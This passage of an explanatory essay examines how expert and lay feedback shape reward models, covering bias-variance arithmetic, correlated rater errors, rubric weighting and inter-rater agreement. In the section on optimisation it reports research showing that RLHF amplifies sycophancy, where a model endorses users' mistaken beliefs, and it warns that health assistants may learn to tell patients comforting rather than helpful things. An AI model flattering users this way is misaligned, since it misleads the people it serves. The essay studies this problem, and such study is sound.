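| 1 | 1.64 | 6 | 7 | 15 |
| 2 | 1.14 | 8 | 11 | 65 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 11 | 16 | No number is enough |
| 20 | 0.69 | 14 | 21 | No number is enough |
| Unlimited | 0.64 | 15 | 24 | No number is enough |

A lay bias of 0.5 raises the number of lay raters needed to beat five experts from eleven to sixteen. With a lay bias of 1.0, five experts are better than any number of lay raters. If both groups had a bias of 0.8, only their variances would matter, and the developer would need more than nine lay raters per expert to do better.

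Pay also affects the choice. The lowest rate Dagens PS found Mercor advertising for doctors was $110 an hour, so an hour from five doctors costs $550. The same money buys an hour from 17 people at $31, the average for AI trainers in general. Seventeen lay raters with a bias of 0.5 would have an error of 0.78, slightly below the five experts' 0.84. These biases and variances are invented, though, and measurements of how much real experts agree would change the error figures.

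A developer could easily misjudge which panel is more accurate. If she hired five new experts every month, their averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.45, compared with 1.34 for five new lay raters. The experts' averages would look consistent, but they would cluster around 6.8. Repeating this with more experts would show her their variance, but she can measure their bias only by comparing them with the target.

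### What the comparison takes for granted

The developer has to know which score she is trying to estimate. If she wanted the score a fully informed clinician would give, and experts gave that score on average, the audience's scores would have the bias of 0.8. Five experts would then have an error of 0.20 and five lay raters 2.44. In their review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) argue that deciding which target to estimate is a more basic problem than fitting a richer model of the annotators.

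The formula also treats the bias as the same on every item. Suppose dietitians overrate detailed plans by 0.8 and underrate brief ones by 0.8. If half the plans are brief, the average bias is zero, and a developer who checked only the average would conclude that the dietitians matched the audience, even though b² is 0.64 for every plan. She could easily correct a constant bias by estimating it from a few plans that the audience had also rated and subtracting it from every rating. To correct a bias that varies, she has to learn which features of an answer cause it.

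The remaining assumption, that experts make independent errors, is the least plausible for people who passed the same examinations.

### Errors that experts share

Suppose the five dietitians all trained at one hospital, where a respected lecturer taught that everyone should eat at fixed hours. Each will mark down a flexible plan, and their errors will tend to go the same way. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two of them, the variance of their average becomes

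(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where σ² is the variance of a single rating. Statisticians call the expression in square brackets the design effect. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) use it to show how little information a large workforce may supply. With 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the design effect is 20.9, so the thousand count for about as much as 48 independent annotators. They chose the correlation as an illustration and note that nobody has directly measured it among the people who give this kind of feedback.

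Correlated errors are also hard to detect in a small panel. If the dietitians' errors each have a variance of 1 and a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the variance of five dietitians' average is 0.44, more than double the 0.20 that independence would give, and the average's expected squared error rises from 0.84 to 1.08. But the lecturer's influence moves all five scores together, so it doesn't show up in the differences among them. The developer sees a variance of only 0.7 within the panel, divides it by five, and concludes that the average has a variance of 0.14. As the correlation rises, the dietitians' scores agree more closely and she overestimates their precision by more.

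Hiring more people from the same hospital does little good. Even an unlimited number of them would have an error of 0.94, because the shared part of their variance, 0.3, acts as a second bias. Five dietitians from five hospitals with unrelated teaching would have an error of 0.84 and cost no more, though they would still have any bias that the whole profession shares.

*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) includes simulations of this problem. The paper proposes a way for a decision aid to learn from experts' consistent decisions, which makes sense if consistency is a sign of knowledge. In one simulation, every expert screened out all the women, whether or not they needed priority. Because the experts were perfectly consistent about women, the method learned their bias. The researchers knew about the bias because they had built it into the simulation,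 but a developer who has only the experts' decisions would see strong agreement and no sign of the bias.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus mainly on a different shared influence, the strain of annotation work. They suggest that annotators who judge distressing material for long periods may come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort, but this is a hypothesis and they have no data to support it. They still draw a useful distinction between correlated errors, which make the panel's average less precise, and a shift in the same direction across all annotators, which remains in the average even if their other errors are independent.

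### From the panel to the reward model

Training on comparisons removes any bias that shifts every answer's rating by the same amount, because only the differences between rewards matter. If dietitians overrated every answer by 0.8, their choices between answers would not change, and neither would the reward model. Bias does harm at this stage when experts favour one kind of answer over another more than the audience does.

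Consider two safe answers to the night worker. The technical one explains how her tablets act on the pancreas and gives carbohydrate in grams. The plain one tells her what to pack and when to eat it. Suppose the experts' reward for the technical answer is 0.8 higher than for the plain one, while the audience's is 0.4 lower. The Bradley–Terry formula turns these differences into choices:

experts: 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)) ≈ 69% choose the technical answer

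audience: 1 / (1 + exp(0.4)) ≈ 40% choose the technical answer

If the audience's preference is the target, the experts' difference of +0.8 is 1.2 too high. More experts would let the developer estimate that difference more precisely but would not bring it closer to the audience's −0.4.

A reward model also applies the experts' preference to questions they never saw. Liu, Shi and Sun describe the reward in its simplest form as a weighted sum of features of the question and answer, with weights fitted to the annotators' choices. If technical wording is one of those features and dietitians' choices give it a positive weight, that weight can also raise the score of a technical answer about tenancy law. Real reward models are more complicated and may learn that technical wording suits some subjects better than others, but only if the feedback includes enough examples of the difference.

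Some reward models give each annotator a reliability parameter, β, which multiplies the reward difference. A large β means that the annotator nearly always chooses the answer with the higher reward, and a β near zero means that she chooses almost at random. This describes a careless annotator well, but not an expert whose preferences differ from the audience's. If the true difference is −0.4, a positive β can never make the technical answer win more than half the time. Only a β of −2 would reproduce the experts' 69%, and it would imply that they deliberately choose the worse answer. If most of the feedback comes from experts, the fitted reward will instead reflect their preferences, and the audience will look unreliable.

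### What optimisation adds

A model that learns from a modest majority of 69 per cent may still give the technical answer nearly every time. Without any restraint, a model that maximises the experts' reward always produces the higher-scoring answer, whether the margin is 0.8 or 0.08.

Developers do apply restraint, by penalising the model for drifting from its starting point. Liu, Shi and Sun give the best possible policy under such a penalty, where τ is the penalty's strength:

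new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / τ)

The experts' reward therefore multiplies the odds of the technical answer by exp(0.8/τ), and the audience's reward multiplies them by exp(−0.4/τ). The table assumes that these are the only two answers and that the model initially gives each half the time.

| Penalty strength τ | Technical answers under the experts' reward | Technical answers under the audience's reward |
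|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 98% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 99.97% | 2% |

When τ is 1, the model happens to reproduce its annotators' split. As the penalty weakens, the 29-point difference between experts and audience grows to 98 points. The last column also shows that optimisation can exaggerate even unbiased feedback: the audience would choose the technical answer 40% of the time, but a model trained on its reward gives that answer only 2% of the time. Many readers would not mind much, because the audience's preference for the plain answer is fairly weak. Expert bias is worse because it makes the model exaggerate a preference opposite to the audience's.

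Adding some audience feedback may not be enough to prevent this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk model a mixed set of judgements as a weighted average of the two groups' choice probabilities. With the numbers above, the technical answer wins most comparisons once experts supply just over a third of the judgements. If experts supply half, it wins 55% of comparisons, and at a τ of 0.1 the trained model gives it 86% of the time.

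In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this result for sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief. Training makes a behaviour more common when the starting model's answers with that behaviour tend to receive higher rewards than its other answers. Training therefore can't amplify technical answers if the starting model never writes them. When the penalty is strong, whether the behaviour becomes more or less common depends on which group of answers has the higher average reward, which in turn depends on the average log-odds of the annotators' choices.

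The average log-odds can favor a different kind of answer than a count of wins does. Suppose annotators choose the technical answer 60% of the time in nine pairs, but only 1% of the time in a tenth, perhaps because that answer's wording conceals a dangerous instruction. The average log-odds is (9 × 0.41 − 4.60)/10, or about −0.1, so light training would make technical answers slightly less common even though annotators usually preferred them. A developer therefore can't predict the effect of a panel's taste just from which way it leans on most pairs.

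Shapira and colleagues also tested their prediction. For each question containing a user's mistaken belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidate answers grew, sycophancy became more common on the questions where agreement had scored higher and less common on the others. The proofs assume unlimited feedback and perfect optimisation, but sycophancy also moved in the predicted direction in these tests with ordinary reward models.

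The closest measurement to the night worker's two answers comes from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), which examined jargon in 2,500 examples from the data behind several widely used reward models. When only one of two responses contained jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The researchers then rewrote answers so that each pair differed mainly in jargon. In one pair about exercise, the plain answer mentions healthy blood pressure and body weight, while the other says that activity "promotes adipocyte lipolysis for BMI normalization". On such pairs, reward models trained on this data disagreed with the majority of three human judges more than half the time.

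A slight preference in the feedback had apparently become a much stronger one in the reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that jargon in the original data often accompanied other qualities, and that people noticed it more once the rewriting had isolated it. The training annotators and the later judges were also different people, which may explain some of the conflict. The effect also varied by feature. Annotators chose answers with lists 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none, a larger imbalance than for jargon, yet the reward models disagreed with the judges on only about 15% of those pairs. The study shows that training can magnify a preference for jargon, but it did not single out domain experts, so it doesn't show whether they have that preference.

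Liu, Shi and Sun warn that further training also moves a language model towards outputs that were rare or absent in the feedback, where the reward model may be least accurate. For example, the dietitians may have preferred grams to handfuls in every comparison. If the reward model learned only that more technical answers score higher, the language model may start writing answers that even the dietitians would find unreadable.

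### How rubric weights settle a conflict

A rubric states its criteria openly, but a panel's bias can enter through the weights. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), by Pan, Xia and colleagues, illustrates this with the question of how to get to campus. One answer names walking and the bus and mentions that walking is free. The other recommends a single option in a few words. Each meets two of four criteria:

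| Criterion | Two options | One option | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | Met | Not met | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | Met | Not met | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | Not met | Met | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | Not met | Met | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The fuller answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under the first weights and loses by the same margin under the second. Two people can agree on every entry in the middle columns and still disagree about which answer is better. A rubric that doesn't specify the weights gives no basis for choosing between the answers.

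The two answers to the night worker create a similar conflict. Suppose the technical answer meets only the criteria for explaining the drug and counting carbohydrate, and the plain answer meets only the criteria for settling on one plan and being readable during a short break. Let w be the combined weight of the first two criteria, with all four weights summing to 1. The technical answer then scores w and the plain one 1 − w, so the technical answer wins if w is above 0.5.

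Suppose the audience's average w is 0.45 and experts' weights follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A single expert has a 31% chance of choosing a weight below 0.5, which would rank the answers as the audience does. The average of five independent experts has a 13% chance of falling below 0.5, and that of fifty has about one chance in 5,000. Each additional expert reduces the expected squared error of the weight, as the formula predicts, but also makes the panel more likely to rank the answers in the wrong order, because random error is less likely to offset the experts' bias.

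A slight disagreement about rubric weights can affect training as much as a severe one, even if it separates the answers' scores by only a narrow margin. Group relative policy optimisation, a common algorithm for training with rubrics, subtracts a group's average reward from each answer's reward and, in its standard form, divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If eight answers score 0.55 and eight score 0.45, the average is 0.50, the standard deviation is 0.05, and the adjusted rewards are +1 and −1. Scores of 0.70 and 0.30 would give the same adjusted rewards.

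If an expert panel doesn't assign weights to its criteria, the grader decides how to weigh them. Pan and colleagues gave six language models the exact results for each criterion and told them to declare a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The models handled every clear case correctly. But on 1,345 conflicts, where they should have withheld a verdict, they picked a winner between 9% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. In 577 cases, a model picked the same answer after the researchers swapped the order of the answers, and that answer always met more criteria, although the instructions had forbidden majority voting. Counting criteria gives them equal weight, so a panel that lists five technical criteria and two practical ones may decide such conflicts in favor of the technical criteria without discussing weights.

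These six models answered without extended reasoning. Three configurations that did reason made 2 errors in 9,720 similar judgements. Reasoning helped less when the researchers supplied ordinary text and left the trade-offs unspecified. Under those conditions, GPT-6.1-sol, a more capable model, picked a winner in 44% of 400 presentations of a conflict, and in 30% it did so without stating the deciding assumption.

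Even if people agree on a rule for combining the criteria, they may disagree about whether an answer meets them. In MultiPref, a dataset of human comparisons, four people judged each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and also gave an overall verdict. Pan and colleagues applied the same strict rule to each person's own criterion scores and found that it contradicted that person's overall verdict in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they substituted the average scores of the other three people, the figure was 28.8%. Scores from one other person did about as badly in a related test, so averaging doesn't explain the gap. Part of the gap probably arises because someone who has just rated an answer as more helpful and truthful is likely to prefer it overall. But the gap is large enough to suggest that a panel's criterion scores can be a poor guide to what a particular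 reader would choose, even when everyone accepts the rule.

Pan and colleagues recommend that evaluators state a range of acceptable weights and accept a verdict only if every weighting in the range supports it. They tried this on HUMAINE, another set of human comparisons with four criteria, letting each criterion carry 20% to 40% of the total weight, so that no single criterion could outweigh the other three combined. This settled 756 conflicts that the strict rule had left open. The new verdicts contradicted the person's overall choice in 3.9% of cases, compared with 0.9% where the strict rule had found a winner.

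The people who set the range still influence the result. In a second version, Pan and colleagues let the criterion for trust, ethics and safety count for up to 55%. The rule then gave no verdict on 238 of the 756 conflicts, and in all of these only that criterion favoured the other answer. A physician who fears a dangerous low might insist on such a range for the meal plans, while the night worker might think it gives too much weight to a risk she knows how to manage.

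## How much experts agree with one another

The comparison between five experts and eleven lay raters used an illustrative assumption that one lay rating has nine times the variance of one expert rating. If real experts disagree almost as much as lay raters do, a small expert panel loses its main advantage and is still biased. Researchers usually report how often two experts reach the same verdict, which is easy to understand but can overstate how much they agree.

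### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose two dietitians each accept or reject 100 answers about diabetes. They do this first for ordinary questions, most of which the model answers well, and then for hard ones.

| Verdicts | Ordinary questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept the answer | 70 | 40 |
| Only the first dietitian accepts it | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second dietitian accepts it | 10 | 10 |
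| Both reject it | 10 | 40 |

Percentage agreement is the share of answers on which the two dietitians give the same verdict, and it is 80% in both columns. But chance would produce more agreement on the ordinary questions, where each dietitian accepts 80% of the answers. Two people who accepted 80% of answers at random would both accept 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both reject 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree 68% of the time. On the hard questions, where each dietitian accepts half the answers, random verdicts would agree 50% of the time.

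Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement above chance by the most that anyone could achieve above chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

ordinary questions: (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

hard questions: (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less. The low kappa for the ordinary questions reflects a real weakness for a developer who wants to catch bad advice, because the second dietitian rejects only 10 of the 20 answers that the first rejects.

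Kappa can also be misleading when nearly all the answers are good. If both dietitians accepted 98 of 100 answers and each rejected one that the other accepted, they would agree 98% of the time but have a kappa of about −0.01. Readers therefore need the counts as well as the percent agreement or kappa.

### Clinicians and professional graders

Developers seldom publish figures on how often their experts agree. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a review in which psychiatrists and psychologists judged more than 1,800 model responses. The conversations involved psychosis or mania, suicide and self-harm, or emotional reliance on the model. The reviewers came from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who have practised in 60 countries. They agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls fair reliability.

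The agreement expected by chance depends on the share of responses that the clinicians found desirable, which OpenAI does not report. The table shows what the lowest and highest reported agreement rates would mean for different shares, if all clinicians were equally strict.

| Share found desirable | Agreement by chance | Kappa if they agree 71% of the time | Kappa if they agree 77% of the time |
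|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.09 | 0.28 |

The upper rows are more plausible because OpenAI chose challenging conversations, in which models often respond badly. But the agreement expected by chance rises as the model improves. The clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses from the new model than from GPT-4o. If the undesirable share fell from 40% to 20% and kappa stayed at 0.4, percentage agreement would rise from 71% to 81%, even though the clinicians would be no better at recognising a bad response.

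Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, asked professionals to compare models' work with a human expert's on tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and real estate. For each of 220 tasks, they took three samples from each model and gave each sample to three graders from the relevant occupation. The graders saw the request, the reference files and the unlabelled pieces of work, and averaged over an hour per comparison. The blinding was imperfect because some models have a recognisable style and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

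A verdict counts as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if she prefers the human's, and 0.5 if she calls a tie. The agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a tie and a win count as half agreement. On average it came to 70.8%. If h, t and m are the shares of verdicts for the human, for a tie and for the model, chance alone would give

chance agreement = 1 − 2hm − t(1 − t)

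The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. If a tenth of all verdicts were ties, it lost 52.4%, tied 10% and won 37.6%, and chance agreement would be about 52%. Agreement of 70.8% would then be 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. For a weak model that lost 80% of its comparisons, tied 10% and won 10%, chance agreement would be 75%, which is higher than the graders' average. Chance may therefore explain much of why graders agreed most about the least capable models.

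Patwardhan and colleagues did not report kappa, on the grounds that losses, ties and wins form an ordered scale. This reason is unconvincing because there are weighted versions of kappa for ordered scales. Correcting for chance agreement also changes the comparison with an automated grader, which agreed with the human graders 65.7% of the time, only 7% below the human figure in relative terms. If chance agreement is 52% for both, the corrected values are 0.29 for the automated grader and 0.40 for the human graders, a relative difference of more than a quarter.

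These figures suggest moderate agreement among experts at best. Neither project asked lay raters to judge the same items, so the results cannot show whether experts vary about as much as lay raters or nine times less.

### Severity, ranking and changes of mind

A single agreement figure also combines different kinds of disagreement. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of research on human feedback, attributes low agreement to unclear tasks, subjectivity and questions with several plausible answers. It cites Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise* for the point that different groups of experts may not agree. Judges can differ in how severe they are, in how they rank cases, and in how much they change from one occasion to the next. Three more dietitians, scoring answers to the night worker from 1 to 10, illustrate the first two differences:

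| Dietitian | Technical answer | Plain answer | "Ask your doctor" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5 | 6 | 3 | 4.7 |
| Lenient | 7 | 8 | 5 | 6.7 |
| Fond of detail | 8 | 7 | 5 | 6.7 |

The strict and lenient dietitians never give the same score, but they would make the same choice in every comparison. The lenient dietitian and the one who likes detail have the same average and give the same score to one answer, but they choose differently between the technical and the plain answer. Percentage agreement on scores is higher for the second pair, so it would mislead a developer who trains on comparisons.

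The error formula combined severity and ranking into one personal deviation because it covered only one meal plan. Severity cancels out in comparisons, as a constant bias does, but differences in ranking remain. If the lenient dietitian gives the plain answer 8 in the morning and 6 after a long shift, her choice also changes, and a developer who asks her only once cannot tell a temporary change from a lasting preference.

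In the figures above, clinicians could have disagreed about which responses were desirable even if they ranked them all identically, because some may have been stricter than others. GDPval's comparisons remove most differences in strictness, except in how readily a grader calls a tie, so its graders probably disagreed because they ranked the work differently or judged it inconsistently.

### Nine experts and the rules they gave

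In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested how often a model could give exactly the same score as a particular expert. The experts were three language-processing researchers and six people from the IT industry, with 6.4 years' experience on average. They had scored business proposals that automated systems wrote from patents, rating each proposal on technical validity, innovativeness, specificity, market size, competitive advantage and the validity of the need it addressed.

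The researchers used a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. It first scored the proposals without any information about the expert. The researchers then adapted it to each expert in several ways, including fine-tuning (further training on a few of the expert's scores) and model editing (a narrower change to the parameters). The edits included the expert's professional background and, in a second version, the criteria she said she used. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the last column in percentage points.

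| Expert | Unadapted | Fine-tuned | Edited with background | Change when criteria were added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8 | 34.2 | 33.8 | +2.0 |
| B | 23.2 | 43.5 | 31.9 | −2.9 |
| C | 2.3 | 29.1 | 23.3 | −2.3 |
| D | 9.4 | 45.9 | 20.3 | 0.0 |
| E | 17.5 | 21.5 | 22.8 | −3.5 |
| F | 15.3 | 27.8 | 28.2 | −0.8 |
| G | 15.0 | 31.0 | 31.7 | −13.3 |
| H | 14.4 | 32.8 | 34.4 | −3.3 |
| I | 14.3 | 33.7 | 38.6 | −4.3 |

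The unadapted model matched expert A a third of the time and expert C about 2% of the time. These rates do not directly measure how much the experts agreed with one another, but the model should have matched experts who scored alike about equally often on similar proposals.

An accuracy of 2.3% is far worse than random guessing on a scale of five or even ten points. The model's scores were probably consistently too high or too low for C, which would be a difference in severity. Exact matches cannot show whether the model also ranked the proposals differently. A high accuracy also doesn't show that an expert judges well, since a model can easily imitate someone who gives nearly every proposal the same score.

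Accuracy also varied by dimension. Across the experts and stages of editing, it averaged 36% for technical validity, 34% for market size and 33% for specificity, but only 10% for competitive advantage, 6% for the validity of the need and 4% for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues suggest that a model can judge the first three from the proposal itself, while the last three require outside knowledge or a judgement of value. Market size fits this explanation poorly, since the researchers say elsewhere that it often requires outside knowledge.

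The criteria came from a questionnaire in which the experts described how they scored each dimension. Adding these criteria lowered accuracy below the background-only level for seven of the nine experts. When the edits also included the experts' explanations of their scores for several example proposals, accuracy was again below that level for seven experts, though not the same seven.

The evidence that the criteria do harm is weaker than the number of falls suggests. Expert G accounts for nearly half of the net fall. The changes for C and F, whose test sets had 43 and 124 scores, are so small that a single prediction could account for each. Seven or more of the eight changes would also be falls about 3.5% of the time if the criteria made no difference and each change was equally likely to go either way. But there is no sign of the improvement expected if the criteria described the experts'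 scoring well.

Lin and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is tacit knowledge, meaning that the experts' scores may depend on experience and trade-offs they cannot put into words. The second is later rationalisation. The experts completed the questionnaire after scoring the proposals, so they may have described reasons that had little to do with their original decisions. A developer could help separate these explanations by asking some experts for their criteria before they score anything. If these criteria predicted the scores much better than criteria given afterwards, rationalisation would be the more likely cause.

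The model or the editing method may also be part of the problem. A small model may be unable to apply a subtle criterion that a larger one could, and researchers developed the editing method mainly to change facts rather than styles of judgement. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model and one editing method, with a few experts on one task.

The experts were not entirely consistent with themselves either. When they rescored some of the proposals about three months later, they gave the same score in only 37.5% of cases, a score one point higher in another 37.5%, and one point lower in the remaining 25%. These percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so they could come from as few as eight scores. If the 37.5% figure is typical, a model that gives the same score as an expert 35% or 40% of the time agrees with her about as often as she repeats her own earlier score.

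### Doctors and weather forecasters

Researchers met the same problem when they wrote the rules for text-generating programs by hand. *Acquiring Correct Knowledge for Natural Language Generation* (Reiter, Sripada and Robertson, 2003) describes one program that wrote letters encouraging people to stop smoking and another that wrote weather forecasts for offshore oil rigs.

A meteorologist gave researchers a spreadsheet of rules for writing forecasts. One rule was to mention a change in wind speed if it exceeded a threshold that depended on how strong the wind was. When the researchers compared this rule with 1,099 human-written forecasts, they found that a rule based on changes in the rate at which the wind rose or fell fitted better. The meteorologist agreed that this was probably the better approach. He had used absolute size partly because people without training in programming or data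 analysis could easily understand it. Lin and colleagues consider two possibilities, and his explanation adds a third, that an expert may knowingly give a rule that is too simple because it is easier to explain.

The forecasts also show that combining the work of experts who are each consistent can produce an inconsistent result. Two of the five forecasters always wrote single-digit wind speeds with a leading zero, as in "05", and the other three never did. The forecasters also differed in how often they mentioned particular speeds, so across all the forecasts "5" appeared 133 times and "05" 49 times, while "06" appeared 531 times and "6" 135 times. A program that chose the more common form of each number would write "5" but "06", a combination that none of the forecasters used.

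For the smoking letters, the researchers asked three doctors, a nurse and a health psychologist to think aloud while they wrote to individual smokers. The experts wrote very different letters. For example, some included practical advice on quitting for people who did not yet intend to quit, while others left it out. The researchers tried group discussions and then relying on one expert, but neither resolved the differences satisfactorily.

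Fifteen months later, one expert wrote new letters for two of the same smokers. The new letters differed from his old ones, and smokers preferred them. Two letters are little evidence, but they suggest that his letters changed partly because he had learned. If so, averaging his old and new judgements would have discarded some of that learning.

### Mistakes, unclear requests and taste

More careful annotators can reduce some kinds of disagreement but not others. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined why people disagreed in MultiPref, the dataset Pan and colleagues used to study rubrics, and in HelpSteer2, another set of judgements on pairs of answers. Not counting mild disagreements, annotators preferred different answers in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones,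 was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the likely causes. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
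| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |

The remaining causes concerned whether and how a model should refuse a request. In one pair of answers, the user had asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and one answer was 356 words long and the other 53. In another pair, the user had told the model to pretend to be a database server. One answer described the server, and the other imitated its command prompt.

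Each cause of disagreement needs a different remedy. A fact-check may settle a disagreement over an error, and the developer can clarify an unclear request or train the model to ask what the user meant. But checking can't settle how long advice about necklaces should be. Sorting disagreements by cause also takes judgement. When three of the researchers classified the same examples, their agreement had a kappa of just under 0.6.

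These annotators were crowdworkers, not experts. Domain experts should notice more errors, but errors contributed to only 14% and 24% of the disputed pairs. Even if experts noticed every error and agreed on how much it mattered, they would resolve at most those shares of the disagreements. Experts might also share more tastes than crowdworkers do, but this would raise their agreement only by adding to the bias that developers need to worry about.

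Zhang and colleagues trained several ordinary reward models and found that they predicted about as clear a winner for disputed pairs of answers as for pairs on which people agreed. The size of the predicted difference in reward was slightly worse than chance at identifying strongly disputed pairs. Models that predicted a range of possible rewards for each answer identified these pairs better, and the best of these models on MultiPref chose the preferred answer about as accurately as the ordinary models.

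### When experts are steadier

Experts seem to vary less when they are confident. Reiter and colleagues saw less variation when experts corrected finished texts than when they wrote their own, and suspected that this was because people making corrections focus on what they are sure about. Nearly all dietitians would probably object to an answer that told the night worker to take her sulfonylurea and skip dinner, but they would be less likely to agree on whether she needs to know the carbohydrate content of rice in grams. A developer who asks for a confidence rating with each judgement could at least see whether experts disagreed on questions they were sure about or unsure about.

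Even a confident, unanimous panel can be wrong. *Bridging the Gap* points out that unclear instructions can lead the whole panel to judge something slightly different from what the developer intended. The members may also share a bias, like the dietitians who trained at one hospital.

The weather forecasters shared a habit of this kind. When the wind changed steadily throughout the forecast period, they often left out the time by which the change would be complete. They did this in 33% of cases, while their next most common choice, the word "later", accounted for 14%. The program copied the omission, but when Reiter and colleagues showed its forecasts to experts, the experts said it was a mistake, because readers should not have to remember when a forecast period ends. The forecasters may simply have been saving time, and other forecasters with the same deadlines might have approved the shorter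 version if asked for feedback.

Some readers of the smoking letters disagreed with the experts' choices. The experts left the medical details of smoking out of the letters they wrote while thinking aloud, so the program left those details out too. It also kept a positive tone and did not try to frighten anyone. Most smokers seemed content with this, but a few wanted more medical information, and some said a more "brutal" letter would have worked better on them.

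## Which standard expert feedback should be measured against

A developer can measure bias in expert feedback only after choosing what the feedback should achieve. For example, whether the experts who wrote to smokers were biased depends on what their letters were for. If the aim was to please smokers, the few requests for something harsher are some evidence of bias. If the aim was to help people quit, only a count of who quit could show bias.

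### Correctness, interests and preference

A developer may want to know whether an answer's claims are true or whether reading it leaves the audience better off, regardless of whether they enjoy it. She may also want to know whether the audience prefers it to the alternatives.

Suppose the night worker with type 2 diabetes asks a model for help three times in one week. First, she forgot yesterday's sulfonylurea tablet and wants to know whether to take two today. The model tells her not to, because a double dose could make her blood sugar dangerously low. Then she asks what "stage 3 chronic kidney disease" means in a letter from her clinic. The model explains that her kidneys filter blood less well than they should and that most people at this stage never need dialysis, and it advises her to keep her next appointment for a blood test. Finally, she asks for a story about a bear at the beach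 to read to her daughter at bedtime.

| Output | Correct? | In her interests? | Preferred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on the missed tablet | A pharmacist can check | Yes, if it is correct and she follows it | She might like a softer tone, but that doesn't change the dose |
| Explanation of the diagnosis | True, though a kidney specialist would call it imprecise | Depends on whether she understands it and goes for the test | Depends on how much bad news she wants at once |
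| Bear story | Hardly applies, as long as it has a bear and a beach | Slightly, if it helps the child sleep | Decides nearly everything |

The explanation of the diagnosis is the hardest case because all three targets apply to it and can give it different scores. Suppose a panel of five physicians gives it an average of 5 out of 10. An audit of its accuracy would give it 5.5, a measure of how well readers understand it and act on it would give it 8, and readers themselves would give it 4 because it frightened them. How accurate the panel is then depends on the target. Its bias is −0.5 against the audit, −3 against the measure of understanding and action, and +1 against the readers' own ratings. If the physicians rate independently and each rating has a variance of 1, the expected squared errors of their average are 0.45, 9.2 and 1.2, respectively.

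People's preferences are most likely to differ from their interests when the truth is unwelcome. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that a health assistant may learn to say what patients find comforting in the moment instead of what helps them over time. *Bridging the Gap* suggests consulting experts for high-stakes work in a particular field and a diverse group of people for general preferences. This is sensible for the tablet and the bear, but the kidney explanation fits both categories, because it is high-stakes medicine and also depends on how one person likes to hear bad news.

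Developers often choose a standard through the wording of their instructions, perhaps without noticing. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to imagine they had sent a request to a chatbot and to rate how happy they would be with each response, which measures preference. A second group checked the same responses for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusals of reasonable requests. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the first group's ratings. Refusals lowered them most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. Training on those ratings would therefore teach a model to avoid refusals more strongly than factual errors.

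### The argument for deferring to experts

People who want experts to guide training usually rely on an argument like this one:

1. Experts know more about the subject than lay raters do.
2. What they know bears on the judgement the developer asks for.
3. Their judgement is therefore closer to the target.
4. So their judgement should guide training.

The argument is very strong for the missed tablet but much weaker for the bear story. The tablet question is about sulfonylureas, which a pharmacist knows more about than the night worker does, and it has a right answer.

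### Do experts know more?

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether crowdworkers notice factual errors. They gave models hidden instructions to answer authoritatively, as if they knew the topic very well, or cautiously, as if they didn't. Crowdworkers checked the answers for errors, and the researchers, standing in for experts, checked a sample. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals.

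| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
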